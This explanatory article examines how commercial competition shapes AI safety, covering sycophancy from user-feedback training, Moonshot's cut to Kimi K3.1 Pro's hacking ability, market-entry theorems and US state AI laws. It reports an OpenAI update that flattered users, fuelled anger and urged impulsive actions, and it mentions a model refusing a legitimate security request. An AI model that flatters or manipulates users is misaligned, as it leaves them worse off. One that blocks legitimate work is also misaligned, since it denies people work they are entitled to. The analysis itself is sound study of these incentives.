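# Safety and alignment as a dimension of competition among AI providers

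## What does it mean for AI providers to compete on safety?

An AI provider is a company that trains an AI model and offers it to the public or to businesses, usually as an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Examples include OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and the Chinese company Moonshot (Kimi). Providers compete mostly on performance, which is how well users think a model does what they ask. They also compete on safety, which is how far a model avoids harming its user, other people or society. Alignment, a related term, is how closely a model's behaviour serves the interests it ought to serve. A model can perform well and still be badly aligned, for instance if it writes fluent, persuasive answers that leave the user worse off.

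Competition tends to improve whatever customers reward, so whether it makes models safer depends on how providers earn money and whether customers can tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

### How providers earn money and learn from their users

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. By early December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom more than 100 million, or roughly one in twelve, were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief that cites Bloomberg. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for companies, and an API, which lets outside developers send requests to the model and pay by use.

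Advertising is the newest of these. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 and shows them to free users and subscribers on its Go plan, 李 reported in *ChatGPT广告业务年化营收破10亿美元，OpenAI再添变现引擎* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The business was running at $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales at the end of November, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure scales up a few busy days or weeks to a full year, so it may not last.

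Each kind of income gives a provider a different reason to care how people use its assistant. Someone who pays a flat monthly fee and chats all day uses more computing without bringing in more money. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, noted that heavy use conflicted with OpenAI's business model for this reason, although ChatGPT's enormous use was also its biggest advantage and the company had to protect it. Advertising weakens the conflict, because every visit is a chance to show an ad. Subscriptions depend on retention, the share of subscribers who remain after a given time. The person who signs a business contract is often not the person who uses the assistant, and has more reason to ask whether the work is correct than whether the conversation was pleasant.

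Users also shape the next model. A provider trains a model on a large amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. User ratings can become part of that score. Lambert quotes OpenAI as saying that, for a 2025 update to its model GPT-4o, it added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It seemed to Lambert that OpenAI had trained a separate scoring model to predict which button a user would press.

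Providers also use user behaviour to decide what to release. In an A/B test, some users get a new version and others keep the old one, and the provider compares how long the two groups stay and how they rate the answers. If the new version does better, the provider releases it to everyone and collects new ratings to help train the next version, a cycle called the retraining loop.

The loop can change a model in ways nobody at the company chose. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and it withdrew the GPT-4o update within days because the model had started to flatter people. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that flattery probably results when the same person writes the question and rates the answer. Users do both when they click a thumbs-up button. Lambert rejects the idea that providers make models flatter users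 deliberately, and reports that the people who train model behaviour do not have retention "remotely on their radar". But Lambert wrote this in May 2025, nine months before ads came to ChatGPT.

The loop may also get faster. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed providers will run reinforcement learning directly on user feedback and so pull ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A provider that releases its model this way sees much less of how people respond to the model.

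### Three things called safety

Providers use the one word for protections that benefit quite different people.

Some aspects of safety protect the user. A model that is safe in this sense gives honest advice and does not feed delusions or encourage lonely people to depend on it. Customers benefit from this, but market demand may not ensure it because they often cannot tell whether a model has these qualities. OpenAI found that its withdrawn update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A person in the middle of an angry conversation may not see an assistant that shares the anger as defective, and may feel that it is the first one to understand them.

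Protecting third parties means that a model does not help with fraud, break-ins or weapons. This benefits the people a criminal would otherwise have harmed, who take no part in the sale. Buyers notice this protection mainly when it gets in their way, as when a model refuses a security engineer's legitimate request. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality and expect markets to provide too little protection against it, because neither buyer nor seller bears the harm. One careful provider may also achieve little if the criminal can use another model.

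Safety also includes protecting society against the largest harms, such as people losing control of very capable systems. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Everyone benefits when that risk is lower, including people who never use an AI model, so a customer who chooses the more careful provider receives only a tiny share of the benefit. The customer also can't see the risk from a conversation with the model. Securities law requires companies to list dangers for investors, but the public has no equivalent document. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else and called for a second prospectus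 to cover them.

### What a buyer can notice

Economists sort a product's qualities by when the buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying (the colour of a coat), from experience qualities, which show only in use (the taste of tinned tuna). Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot reliably judge even afterwards. The usual example is a car repair, where the owner can see that the car runs but never learns whether it needed the new part.

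An AI assistant's price and published test scores are search qualities, and whether its code runs is an experience quality. Others are credence qualities, or close to it: whether its advice about a divorce was sound, whether months of conversation have shifted its user's opinions, and whether it would help a stranger attack a hospital's computers.

Most aspects of safety are credence qualities, which buyers can't judge even after using a product, but some do show in use. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay sceptical of competition as a safeguard, accepts that customers get upset when a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, and that once one provider finds a fix, the others come under pressure to match it. Providers can also publish test results, which let buyers compare qualities they couldn't otherwise see, provided they trust the test. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example,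 it reported that 8.3% of the model's claims were false in an in-house test built to provoke mistakes, compared with 23.4% for the previous model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

### Flattery, influence and restraint

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Suppose a user writes, "I have six months' rent saved and I'm quitting on Friday to open a bakery. Good idea?" A flattering assistant might answer, "I love this. Most people never find the courage to follow their passion, and you have. Go for it!" A candid one might answer, "It could work, but six months' rent isn't much, because a new bakery can take longer than that to cover its costs. Could you try a weekend market stall before you resign?"

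The candid answer is at least as warm as the flattering one, and more useful. But on Friday, when the user can click the thumbs-up button, they have no way of knowing that. If the bakery fails a year later, the provider receives no rating.

Cultivating user influence is a broader practice of shaping users' tastes, beliefs or attachment so that they rate a model higher and return more often. It changes users' standards, whereas ordinary product improvement makes the model better by the standards they already have. A provider could do this through flattery, by giving its assistant a personality that acts hurt when the user says goodbye, or by gradually getting people used to the style of answer its model produces best. The answers might all be accurate.

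Restraint is a provider's decision not to cultivate influence over its users although it could. A company that lacks the data or the skill to do so is not showing restraint. This condition also makes restraint hard to advertise. Anthropic sells its assistant as free of ads and attacked OpenAI's advertising in a Super Bowl commercial, as 李 reported, while OpenAI replies that it labels its ads clearly and that they have no effect on ChatGPT's answers. Anyone can check whether an assistant carries ads, but it is much harder to check whether its answers interfere with the user's judgement. A provider without ads may still have a reason to influence users, because it wants them to renew their subscriptions.

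### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance a provider gives up to make a model safer. If the tax is close to zero, safety and commercial success hardly conflict, but if it is large, a careful provider loses customers to its rivals.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current case involving the safety of third parties. Moonshot launched the model in October 2026 and published its weights, the files that allow anyone to run and modify it, on November 4. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that publishing weights leaves a developer less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Moonshot therefore had to build any protection it wanted into the model before publishing the weights.

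According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that its model was getting steadily better at hacking as its training grew. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning, removed both, and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and tasks included.

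The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still succeeds 81% of the time, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Moonshot's stated aim was only that its open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that standard, Moonshot can release models that are better at hacking as the best closed models improve. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers could already download a slightly better model.

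Ordinary users seem to have lost little. Constantin reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on a common capability index on December 3, with 337 points against 368 for the best closed model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, compared with 95 days for Kimi K3 at its release.

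None of these figures measures the tax exactly. Neither Constantin nor Maier gives a coding score for the version that kept the hacking material, and K3.1 Pro had far more reinforcement learning than K3, which could have hidden a loss. The tax is also higher for some users than for others. A security team that wants to find the holes in its own software before criminals do needs the skill that Moonshot cut, so the released model is plainly worse for that team.

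Sycophancy is a harder case because many users may enjoy flattery, whereas Moonshot could remove something that most of its customers never asked for. Since performance means quality as users judge it, removing flattery can lower a model's performance even while improving its advice.

### A race to the bottom or a race to the top

People who expect a race to the bottom on safety point to incentives. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told Axios (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*, 2026) that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", Anthropic most strikingly because it had talked the most about safety. He also blames the companies for the race itself. He says they stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. On this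 view, good intentions do not help much, because a provider that slows down alone falls behind. Anthropic's S-1 filing lends this some support. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, reports that the company will not slow frontier development by itself and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own AI research.

Anthropic hopes to start what it calls a "race to the top", in which it shows that a leading developer can put safety first, safety becomes a selling point, and other developers have to become safer to keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the effect to a gravitational pull, which a company can exert only if it is competitive and at times leads the industry. Supporters can point to the days after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon in early 2026, when its app rose to the top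 of Apple's download chart. But the effect depends on customers, prospective employees or governments noticing that one developer is safer and acting on it. That is easier to imagine for a public quarrel or a model that visibly misbehaves than for credence qualities, which buyers can't verify even after using a product and which make up most of safety.

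## Do safety requirements keep new companies out?

Predictions of a race to the bottom or a race to the top are about companies that already compete, but safety requirements can also affect which companies enter the market. Testing, documentation and audits cost money that a small company may not have, so strict requirements could protect large providers from new rivals. But regulators and journalists also scrutinize a large provider more closely when its model misbehaves, and a new company may benefit from receiving less scrutiny.

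*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) mathematically compares a company already established in the market (the incumbent) with one trying to enter it (the entrant). The market-entry threshold is the minimum amount of training data the entrant needs to match the incumbent's performance. If the threshold is high, new companies stay out.

Safety in their analysis means avoiding anything that could damage a company's reputation, such as a chatbot that threatens its users, safeguards that users can get around, or the release of dangerous information. These examples cover harm both to users and to other people.

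### Two targets for one model

Jagadeesan and colleagues replace the language model with a much simpler model, linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding the results. They chose it because its error falls with more data in much the same pattern as a language model's, and because mathematicians know how to analyse it.

Each input x has an ideal output for performance, ⟨β₁, x⟩, and one for safety, ⟨β₂, x⟩. Here β₁ and β₂ are lists of weights, and the angle brackets mean multiplying each number in x by its matching weight and adding the results. A trained model's performance loss is the average squared distance between its outputs and the ideal outputs for performance, and its safety loss is the average squared distance from the ideal outputs for safety.

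Suppose the output is the amount of detail in an answer, on a scale from 0 to 10. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the most useful answer might score 10 and the safest might score 4.

Each company starts with N unlabelled inputs. It labels a share α (alpha) of them with the performance answer and the remaining 1 − α with the safety answer. A real provider similarly chooses how many of its training examples show a helpful reply and how many show a cautious one. The company then trains by ridge regression, which picks the weights that minimise the average squared error on the labelled data plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, so the model follows individual examples less closely.

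A company suffers reputational damage if its safety loss exceeds a limit τ (tau), so a lower τ is stricter. The incumbent has a stricter limit than the entrant because, according to Jagadeesan and colleagues, regulators impose heavier duties on companies that train with a lot of computing power, and the public is more likely to discover a failure in a product that receives a huge number of queries. Each company chooses the α and λ that minimize its performance loss while keeping its safety loss within its limit.

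One assumption is that users choose whichever model performs best and ignore safety, while companies care about safety only because of reputational damage and provide no more of it than their limits require. This is reasonable for qualities that users can't judge for themselves, but it fits less well with a business customer that asks for test results before signing a contract.

### An incumbent with infinite data

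In Theorem 1, the incumbent has infinite data, and the entrant's only advantage is that it has no safety limit.

With infinite data the incumbent doesn't need the penalty, so it sets λ to zero, and its model learns a weighted average of the two targets. If 80% of its labels are for performance, the answer about cleaning products gets a detail score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. More data would not move that score closer to 10, because the two kinds of labels have different targets.

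The two targets are 6 points apart on this question. The model misses the performance target by 1.2, which is (1 − α) × 6, and the safety target by 4.8, which is α × 6. Let L be the average squared gap between the two targets over all inputs. Then:

performance loss = (1 − α)² L

safety loss = α² L

The incumbent wants α to be as high as possible, but α²L must not exceed τ, so it chooses α = √(τ/L). Its performance loss is then (√L − √τ)², the lowest it can reach without damaging its reputation.

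The entrant has no limit, so it labels all its data for performance. It is only short of data, and its loss falls roughly in proportion to N^(−ν), where ν (nu) measures how quickly data improves a model. The entrant catches up when N^(−ν) equals (√L − √τ)². Solving for N gives the market-entry threshold, up to a constant multiplier:

threshold ∝ (√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

This number is finite whenever τ is smaller than L, meaning that the limit forces the incumbent to give up some performance. A new company then needs only a finite amount of data to match an incumbent that has an infinite amount.

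This worked example uses L = 1 and ν = 0.34, a value that Jagadeesan and colleagues take from earlier research on language models.

| Incumbent's limit τ | Share of labels for performance α | Incumbent's performance loss | Data the entrant needs (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 3.7 |
| 0.49 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 20 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 219 |

Loosening the incumbent's limit from 0.25 to 0.64 shrinks √L − √τ from 0.5 to 0.2, a factor of 2.5, so the entrant needs 2.5^(2/0.34), or about 219, times as much data. A limit of 0.25 is the strictest the theorem covers, because Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that both companies can use at least half of their labels for performance. The formula leaves out a constant, so it can be used to calculate ratios between data requirements, but not how many documents or conversations an entrant needs.

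The ratios are large because ν is small. Language models improve slowly with more data, so closing a small gap takes a great deal of data. If ν were 1, the same change in the limit would raise the entrant's requirement only 6.25-fold.

The entrant also needs more data when safety and performance conflict less. Halving L to 0.5, with τ still at 0.25, raises the amount it needs about 180-fold, because the incumbent now gives up much less performance to stay within its limit. An entrant therefore benefits when the incumbent's alignment tax is large. Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have affected ordinary users little, and a safety measure of that kind would do almost nothing to help a rival enter the market.

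### Why extra data helps the incumbent less and less

No company has infinite data, so Theorem 4 assumes the incumbent has a finite dataset of size N_I, while the entrant still has no safety limit. The threshold is then proportional to N_I raised to an exponent. As N_I grows, the exponent falls from 1 to 1/(ν + 1), which is 0.75 when ν is 0.34, and then to 0.

When the incumbent's dataset is small, a tenfold increase in its size multiplies the data the entrant needs by ten. In the middle range, the same increase multiplies the data the entrant needs by only about 5.6. Once the incumbent's dataset is very large, further growth doesn't increase what the entrant needs, and the threshold is the same as in Theorem 1. The stricter the incumbent's limit, the sooner it reaches this point. Jagadeesan and colleagues caution that the middle range covers only a limited span of dataset sizes.

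The exponent falls because contradictory labels make additional data less useful. Part of the incumbent's performance loss is finite-data error, which comes from training on too few examples and shrinks as the dataset grows. Another part is mixture error, which comes from fitting an average of two targets and remains however large the dataset is.

The remaining part is overfitting. The company chooses at random which inputs get which kind of label, so of two similar questions about cleaning products, one may get a detailed label and the other a guarded one. A model that fits both closely will answer the next such question erratically. The incumbent can reduce this error by using a larger λ, but that also stops the model from learning fine distinctions that would improve its performance.

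With little data, the finite-data error outweighs the others, and labelling some examples for safety barely raises the incumbent's loss. With more data, the incumbent has to use a larger λ than it otherwise would, and its loss falls with an exponent of about 0.25, compared with 0.34 for the entrant. Ten times as much data would cut the incumbent's loss by 44% and the entrant's by 54%. Eventually only the mixture error matters, and more data hardly helps the incumbent.

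The usual argument for lasting dominance is that a company with more users collects more data, trains a better model and attracts still more users. If Theorem 4 roughly holds in practice, safety pressure weakens that cycle most for the companies that have the most data.

### When the entrant has a limit too

In Theorem 5, the incumbent again has infinite data, but the entrant also has a safety limit, looser than the incumbent's. Each company's limit sets a minimum performance loss, which the company could reach only with infinite data. When L is 1, limits of 0.64 for the incumbent and 0.81 for the entrant produce minimum losses of 0.04 and 0.01. The difference, D, is 0.03, so the entrant can enter the market if its shortage of data adds no more than 0.03 to its loss.

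As the two limits converge, D shrinks and the entrant needs more data. The threshold is proportional to D^(−2.94) while D is fairly large and to D^(−3.94) once it is small, so halving D requires nearly 8 times as much data at first and about 15 times as much later. The requirement grows faster when D is small because the entrant then has to label some of its own data for safety, and contradictory labels slow its progress too. For some kinds of data the exponent rises even further, but not for any kind consistent with a ν of 0.34.

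If the limits are equal, D is zero and no finite amount of data lets the entrant match an incumbent with infinite data. To match an incumbent with a finite dataset, the entrant would need just as much data. So a uniform safety standard does not make entry easier, however much it reduces the incumbent's performance.

For these theorems, Jagadeesan and colleagues calculate the safety loss as though every company had infinite data. When they remove this assumption in an appendix, Theorem 1 still holds, and they prove weaker versions of Theorems 4 and 5. They do not test any of the results against the history of actual companies.

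### Getting in by being less safe

The entrant in this analysis gets into the market because it can be less safe than the incumbent, not because it has better ideas or engineers. In the first row of the table, the incumbent's safety loss is 0.25 and the entrant's would be about 1, so users who switch would get a model with about four times the safety loss.

Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that greater scrutiny of dominant companies can encourage competition, but they acknowledge that small companies exploit their freedom to commit more violations, which "leads to a race to the bottom for safety". Their analysis fixes the safety limits from the start, so neither company adjusts its safety in response to the other's.

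They also leave open whether the entrant would survive. If it succeeded, it would gain users and then attract the scrutiny the incumbent had faced. Its limit would then be as strict as its rival's, and with less data it would fall behind again, unless its new users had supplied enough in the meantime.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point to other advantages of being early that could affect the outcome: user data that improves the next version, better in-house models that speed up a laboratory's own research, and the trouble users have in leaving an assistant that has learned their habits. All of these make entry harder than it is in the theorems. Users in the theorems switch as soon as another model is equally good, but users who would lose something by switching would wait for one that is clearly better. An entrant that won them over, however, might keep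 them even after its safety limit tightened.

New companies lose this opening when safety and performance require the same thing. Jagadeesan and colleagues give the example of a model that has to work well for several groups of people. If one model can serve every group perfectly, a company with infinite data can train it and keep all its users, however closely the public watches the company. Factual accuracy may also improve both safety and performance for many business customers. For a law firm checking contracts, an assistant that is right more often is both safer and better at the task.

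In some markets, the entrant rather than the large company may also face the stricter limit, and the same mathematics would then favour the incumbent. A scandal that a large provider survives could put a small one out of business, and a bank or hospital may demand more reassurance from a supplier it has never heard of than from Google.

Training data is only one barrier to entry, and the theorems don't cover the cost of computing hardware or of reaching customers. On the other hand, they assume that all users want the same thing. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that a new company could specialise in the queries that matter to some users, which might allow it to enter the market without any advantage from lax safety.

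### The cost of complying

In these theorems, safety lowers a company's performance but adds no expense, whereas the common objection to safety rules is about money. Many compliance costs are fixed, meaning they depend little on how many customers a company has. If complying with a law costs $2 million a year, that is 20% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 million, and 0.2% for one that takes in $1 billion.

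*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes and disputes the objection that safety requirements keep new companies out. According to the objection, safety assessments take money away from developing the model, approval procedures delay its launch, and a startup that depends on venture capital may have to choose between complying and surviving. The argument is plausible for a very small company, but it needs evidence about how large the costs are and whether they keep companies out.

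The best-known evidence comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and gave people the right to see, correct and erase the data that apps held about them. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It concluded that the regulation drove out about a third of the available apps, and that launches of new ones fell by half in the following quarters.

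NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the same research, reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, so the missing apps included ones that many people would have used. Janßen and colleagues also estimated how users and developers behave, and used the estimates to compare the long-run app market with and without the GDPR. Total app use and consumer surplus, the value that people get from apps beyond what they pay for them, were both about a third lower with the GDPR. Users did benefit from the remaining apps becoming less intrusive.

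The GDPR may not explain the whole decline. Apps left the Play Store in several waves during 2018. One wave ended in late April, about a month before the regulation took effect, and another began on May 19, six days before. Some of these exits could be due to developers preparing early, but others could be due to unrelated changes in the store. The fall in new apps is stronger evidence of an effect, since removing old apps would not by itself stop developers from launching new ones.

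For AI providers, the GDPR is mainly evidence about rules that apply to small and large companies alike. Such rules impose fixed costs on entrants and, by Theorem 5, give them no performance advantage to offset those costs. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect entry to become easier if only dominant companies face stricter privacy scrutiny, and the Play Store figures do not contradict this.

The comparison also exaggerates the burden on a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Two people can build an app, and a lawyer's bill might well stop them, but a frontier company needs far more money before it has a model to regulate. New York's law on frontier models originally included a threshold of $100 million in computing costs. The hypothetical $2 million compliance bill would add 2% to that.

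### Which companies AI laws exempt

Jagadeesan and colleagues cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a California bill, SB 1047, as evidence that the law treats large AI companies more strictly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But the state laws passed since then also treat companies differently according to size.

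California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has two thresholds. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have annual revenue above $500 million. Most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that meet both conditions, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so a new company with a very powerful model but little revenue is exempt from most of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that some duties still apply to frontier developers of any size.

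A California Assembly committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to the bill to avoid overburdening smaller startups. According to a later Assembly analysis, the bill's supporters responded to opponents' concerns by raising the threshold to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

Other states have copied California's definition. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to replace its own thresholds with California's (Maldonado, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*). Illinois followed in July with a law that uses the same definition but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which the other two laws do not. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step further. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses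 a "systemic risk" above a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. The presumption applies regardless of revenue, but a developer can rebut it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

These laws mostly aim to protect society from catastrophic risk, which Maldonado summarises as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. They have little to do with whether an assistant flatters its users, and they don't set a maximum level of harm like τ. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists their main elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so the exemptions mainly spare small companies a fixed cost. The exemptions could still widen the gap between the two limits indirectly, because large developers have to publish their safety plans, which gives journalists and critics more grounds to criticise them.

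The direct legal pressure on large developers is modest. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to CCIA, a trade association for the computer and communications industry. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million revenue threshold. The bad publicity would probably hurt such a company more than the fine.

A company's size is also an imperfect guide to how risky its models are. CCIA objects that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models with capabilities similar to those of large developers' models. California's legislators accepted part of this argument, writing in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

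Maldonado explains that a capable model can fall below the compute threshold because training methods keep getting more efficient. A developer can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and gives it much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. A new company that does this may avoid the heavier rules and also need less data of its own. Efficient training can bring an incumbent's models below the threshold too. At the same time, a fixed threshold covers more models as the industry spends more on computing. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

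The revenue test doesn't separate incumbents from entrants very well either. *More on SB 53*, a critique of the Californian law, notes that the $500 million threshold counts revenue from everything a company sells, not only AI. A carmaker that trained its first frontier model would therefore count as a large developer even if nobody had used the model, while an AI company with $400 million in revenue and millions of users would not.

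Congress could change these thresholds. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reported on a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. Maldonado notes that the draft defines a frontier model the same way California does, so replacing the state laws with a federal one would not necessarily change which models count.

A company that grows past a threshold takes on the heavier duties all at once. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the worry that this "regulatory cliff" will lead companies to stay just below 10^26 operations, or to structure themselves to keep revenue under $500 million. In Illinois, a company that becomes a large developer after audits begin in January 2028 will have 90 days to hire an auditor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures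 Act*. An entrant that succeeded by being less safe than its rivals would have about that long to prepare for its first independent audit.

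## Does competition raise or lower the safety that companies choose?

The theorems on market entry assume that every company's safety limit is fixed in advance. When companies choose their own level of safety, competition can raise or lower it, depending largely on what customers notice and who pays when something goes wrong.

In a made-up example, two providers sell otherwise identical assistants. Each can make its assistant safe for users, for example by removing flattery, but this lowers its performance by 0.3. The safety is worth 0.5 to each user, but a user notices it only with probability q. On average, the safe assistant therefore seems better than the unsafe one by 0.5q − 0.3, which is positive only if q is above 0.6, even though every user would actually be better off by 0.2 with the safe one.

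Users also have habits and tastes, so the less appealing assistant keeps some of them. Economists often represent this with a logit formula:

safe provider's market share = 1 / (1 + e^(0.3 − 0.5q))

Against an unsafe rival, the safe provider gets about 45% of users when q is 0.2 and about 54% when q is 0.9.

When q is 0.2, a provider gains five percentage points of market share by dropping safety, whatever its rival does. Its share rises from 50% to 55% if the rival is safe, and from 45% to 50% if the rival is not. Both therefore drop safety. They split the market evenly, as they would have if both had stayed safe, but every user is 0.2 worse off. When q is 0.9, the same reasoning leads both to choose safety.

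Fiercer competition strengthens whichever effect is already there. If users were four times as sensitive to the difference between the assistants, the safe provider would get only 31% of users at q = 0.2, but 65% at q = 0.9.

The same loss of performance might protect strangers instead of users, for instance because the model refuses to make fake nude images of real people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives such images as an example of harm to third parties. If users don't value protecting strangers, the safe provider gets about 43% of users even when everyone notices the protection. Visibility helps only if users care about strangers, or if a court, regulator or business customer penalizes the provider for the harm.

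### When customers can judge what they get

Economists have long argued that a company may keep its quality high even if customers can't check it before buying. In 1981 Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler attributed this to repeat purchases. A company that secretly lowers its quality saves money until its customers find out, and then loses the profit from their future purchases. In 1983 Carl Shapiro worked out how large that profit has to be for the company to keep its quality high.

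Suppose that skimping on safety saves a provider $2 per user per month, and that the provider discounts future money by 1% a month. If users find out after a month and leave, a profit of 2 cents per user per month is enough to deter this. If they find out after two years, the profit has to be about 54 cents, and after ten years about $4.60. Reputation is therefore a stronger deterrent against problems users notice quickly, such as crashes or invented court cases, than against a model slowly making its users more dependent. It also works only if the provider has profit to lose, so rivals that drive prices down to cost can weaken it.

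Competition looks better still in *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025). Each firm trains a model that makes predictions for users, and each user picks at random among the firms that predict correctly for them, or picks none if no firm does. User welfare is the share of users for whom at least one firm predicts correctly.

With two firms, each firm gets all the users for whom it alone is right and half of those for whom both are right. If there are 100 users and both firms use the same model, which is right for 80 of them, each firm gets 40 users and the other 20 choose neither. One firm then switches to a model that is right for only 76 users, including 15 of those 20. It now gets those 15 users and half of the other 61, so its share rises to 45.5. The rival's share also rises, to 49.5, because it is now the only accurate firm for 19 users. The number of users with an accurate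 prediction goes from 80 to 95, although one model has become less accurate.

In experiments on synthetic and real data, Einav and Rosenfeld find that welfare is usually highest with only a few firms, after each has updated its model once. They recommend encouraging firms to make their models public, so that rivals can see which users still lack a good service.

The argument is weaker for AI assistants because it assumes that users go only to firms that are right. Someone asking whether to leave a job and open a bakery doesn't know the right answer. If users choose the assistant whose answer feels right, firms will specialise in telling different groups what each wants to hear.

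Even when users recognise quality, adding a model to the market can leave them worse off on average if platforms compete for the same users. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) give an example in *Market Games for Generative Models*, which separates the companies that train models from the platforms that offer them to users. The example has two equally large groups of users and two platforms. At first, each platform picks a different model, so one group gets a model that scores 0.90 for it and the other gets one that scores 0.80, an average of 0.85. When a third model with broader appeal becomes available, both platforms switch to it and the average falls slightly, to 0.84.

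### When several companies share the work

Many people use AI through another business, such as a travel agency with a customer-service chatbot. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one provider that sells model access to several competing firms. Safety here means avoiding ordinary accidents, such as an abusive reply or bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. When accidents happen, the firms face fines and damage to their reputations, while the provider suffers no direct loss. Both the provider and the firms can buy more safety training.

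Competition makes the agencies more careful than they would be if they maximised their joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from the others. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one agency's accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry, because part of its gain is profit that its rivals lose. Joint profit leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, so the extra care may not be excessive.

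But adding more agencies reduces how much each invests in safety, because each one sells less. The provider also tends to invest too little, because its safety training benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit when it bargains over the price of access. The provider can therefore leave too much of the safety work to the competing agencies, even if they take accidents seriously.

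Tsoy's conclusions depend on companies paying for accidents, and he excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes that extra safety training never makes the model less useful, so it adds nothing to the alignment tax.

A similar division of labour can make regulation backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a general-purpose provider that brings a model to some level of safety and a specialist that then improves it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two companies share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. In the simplest version, each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

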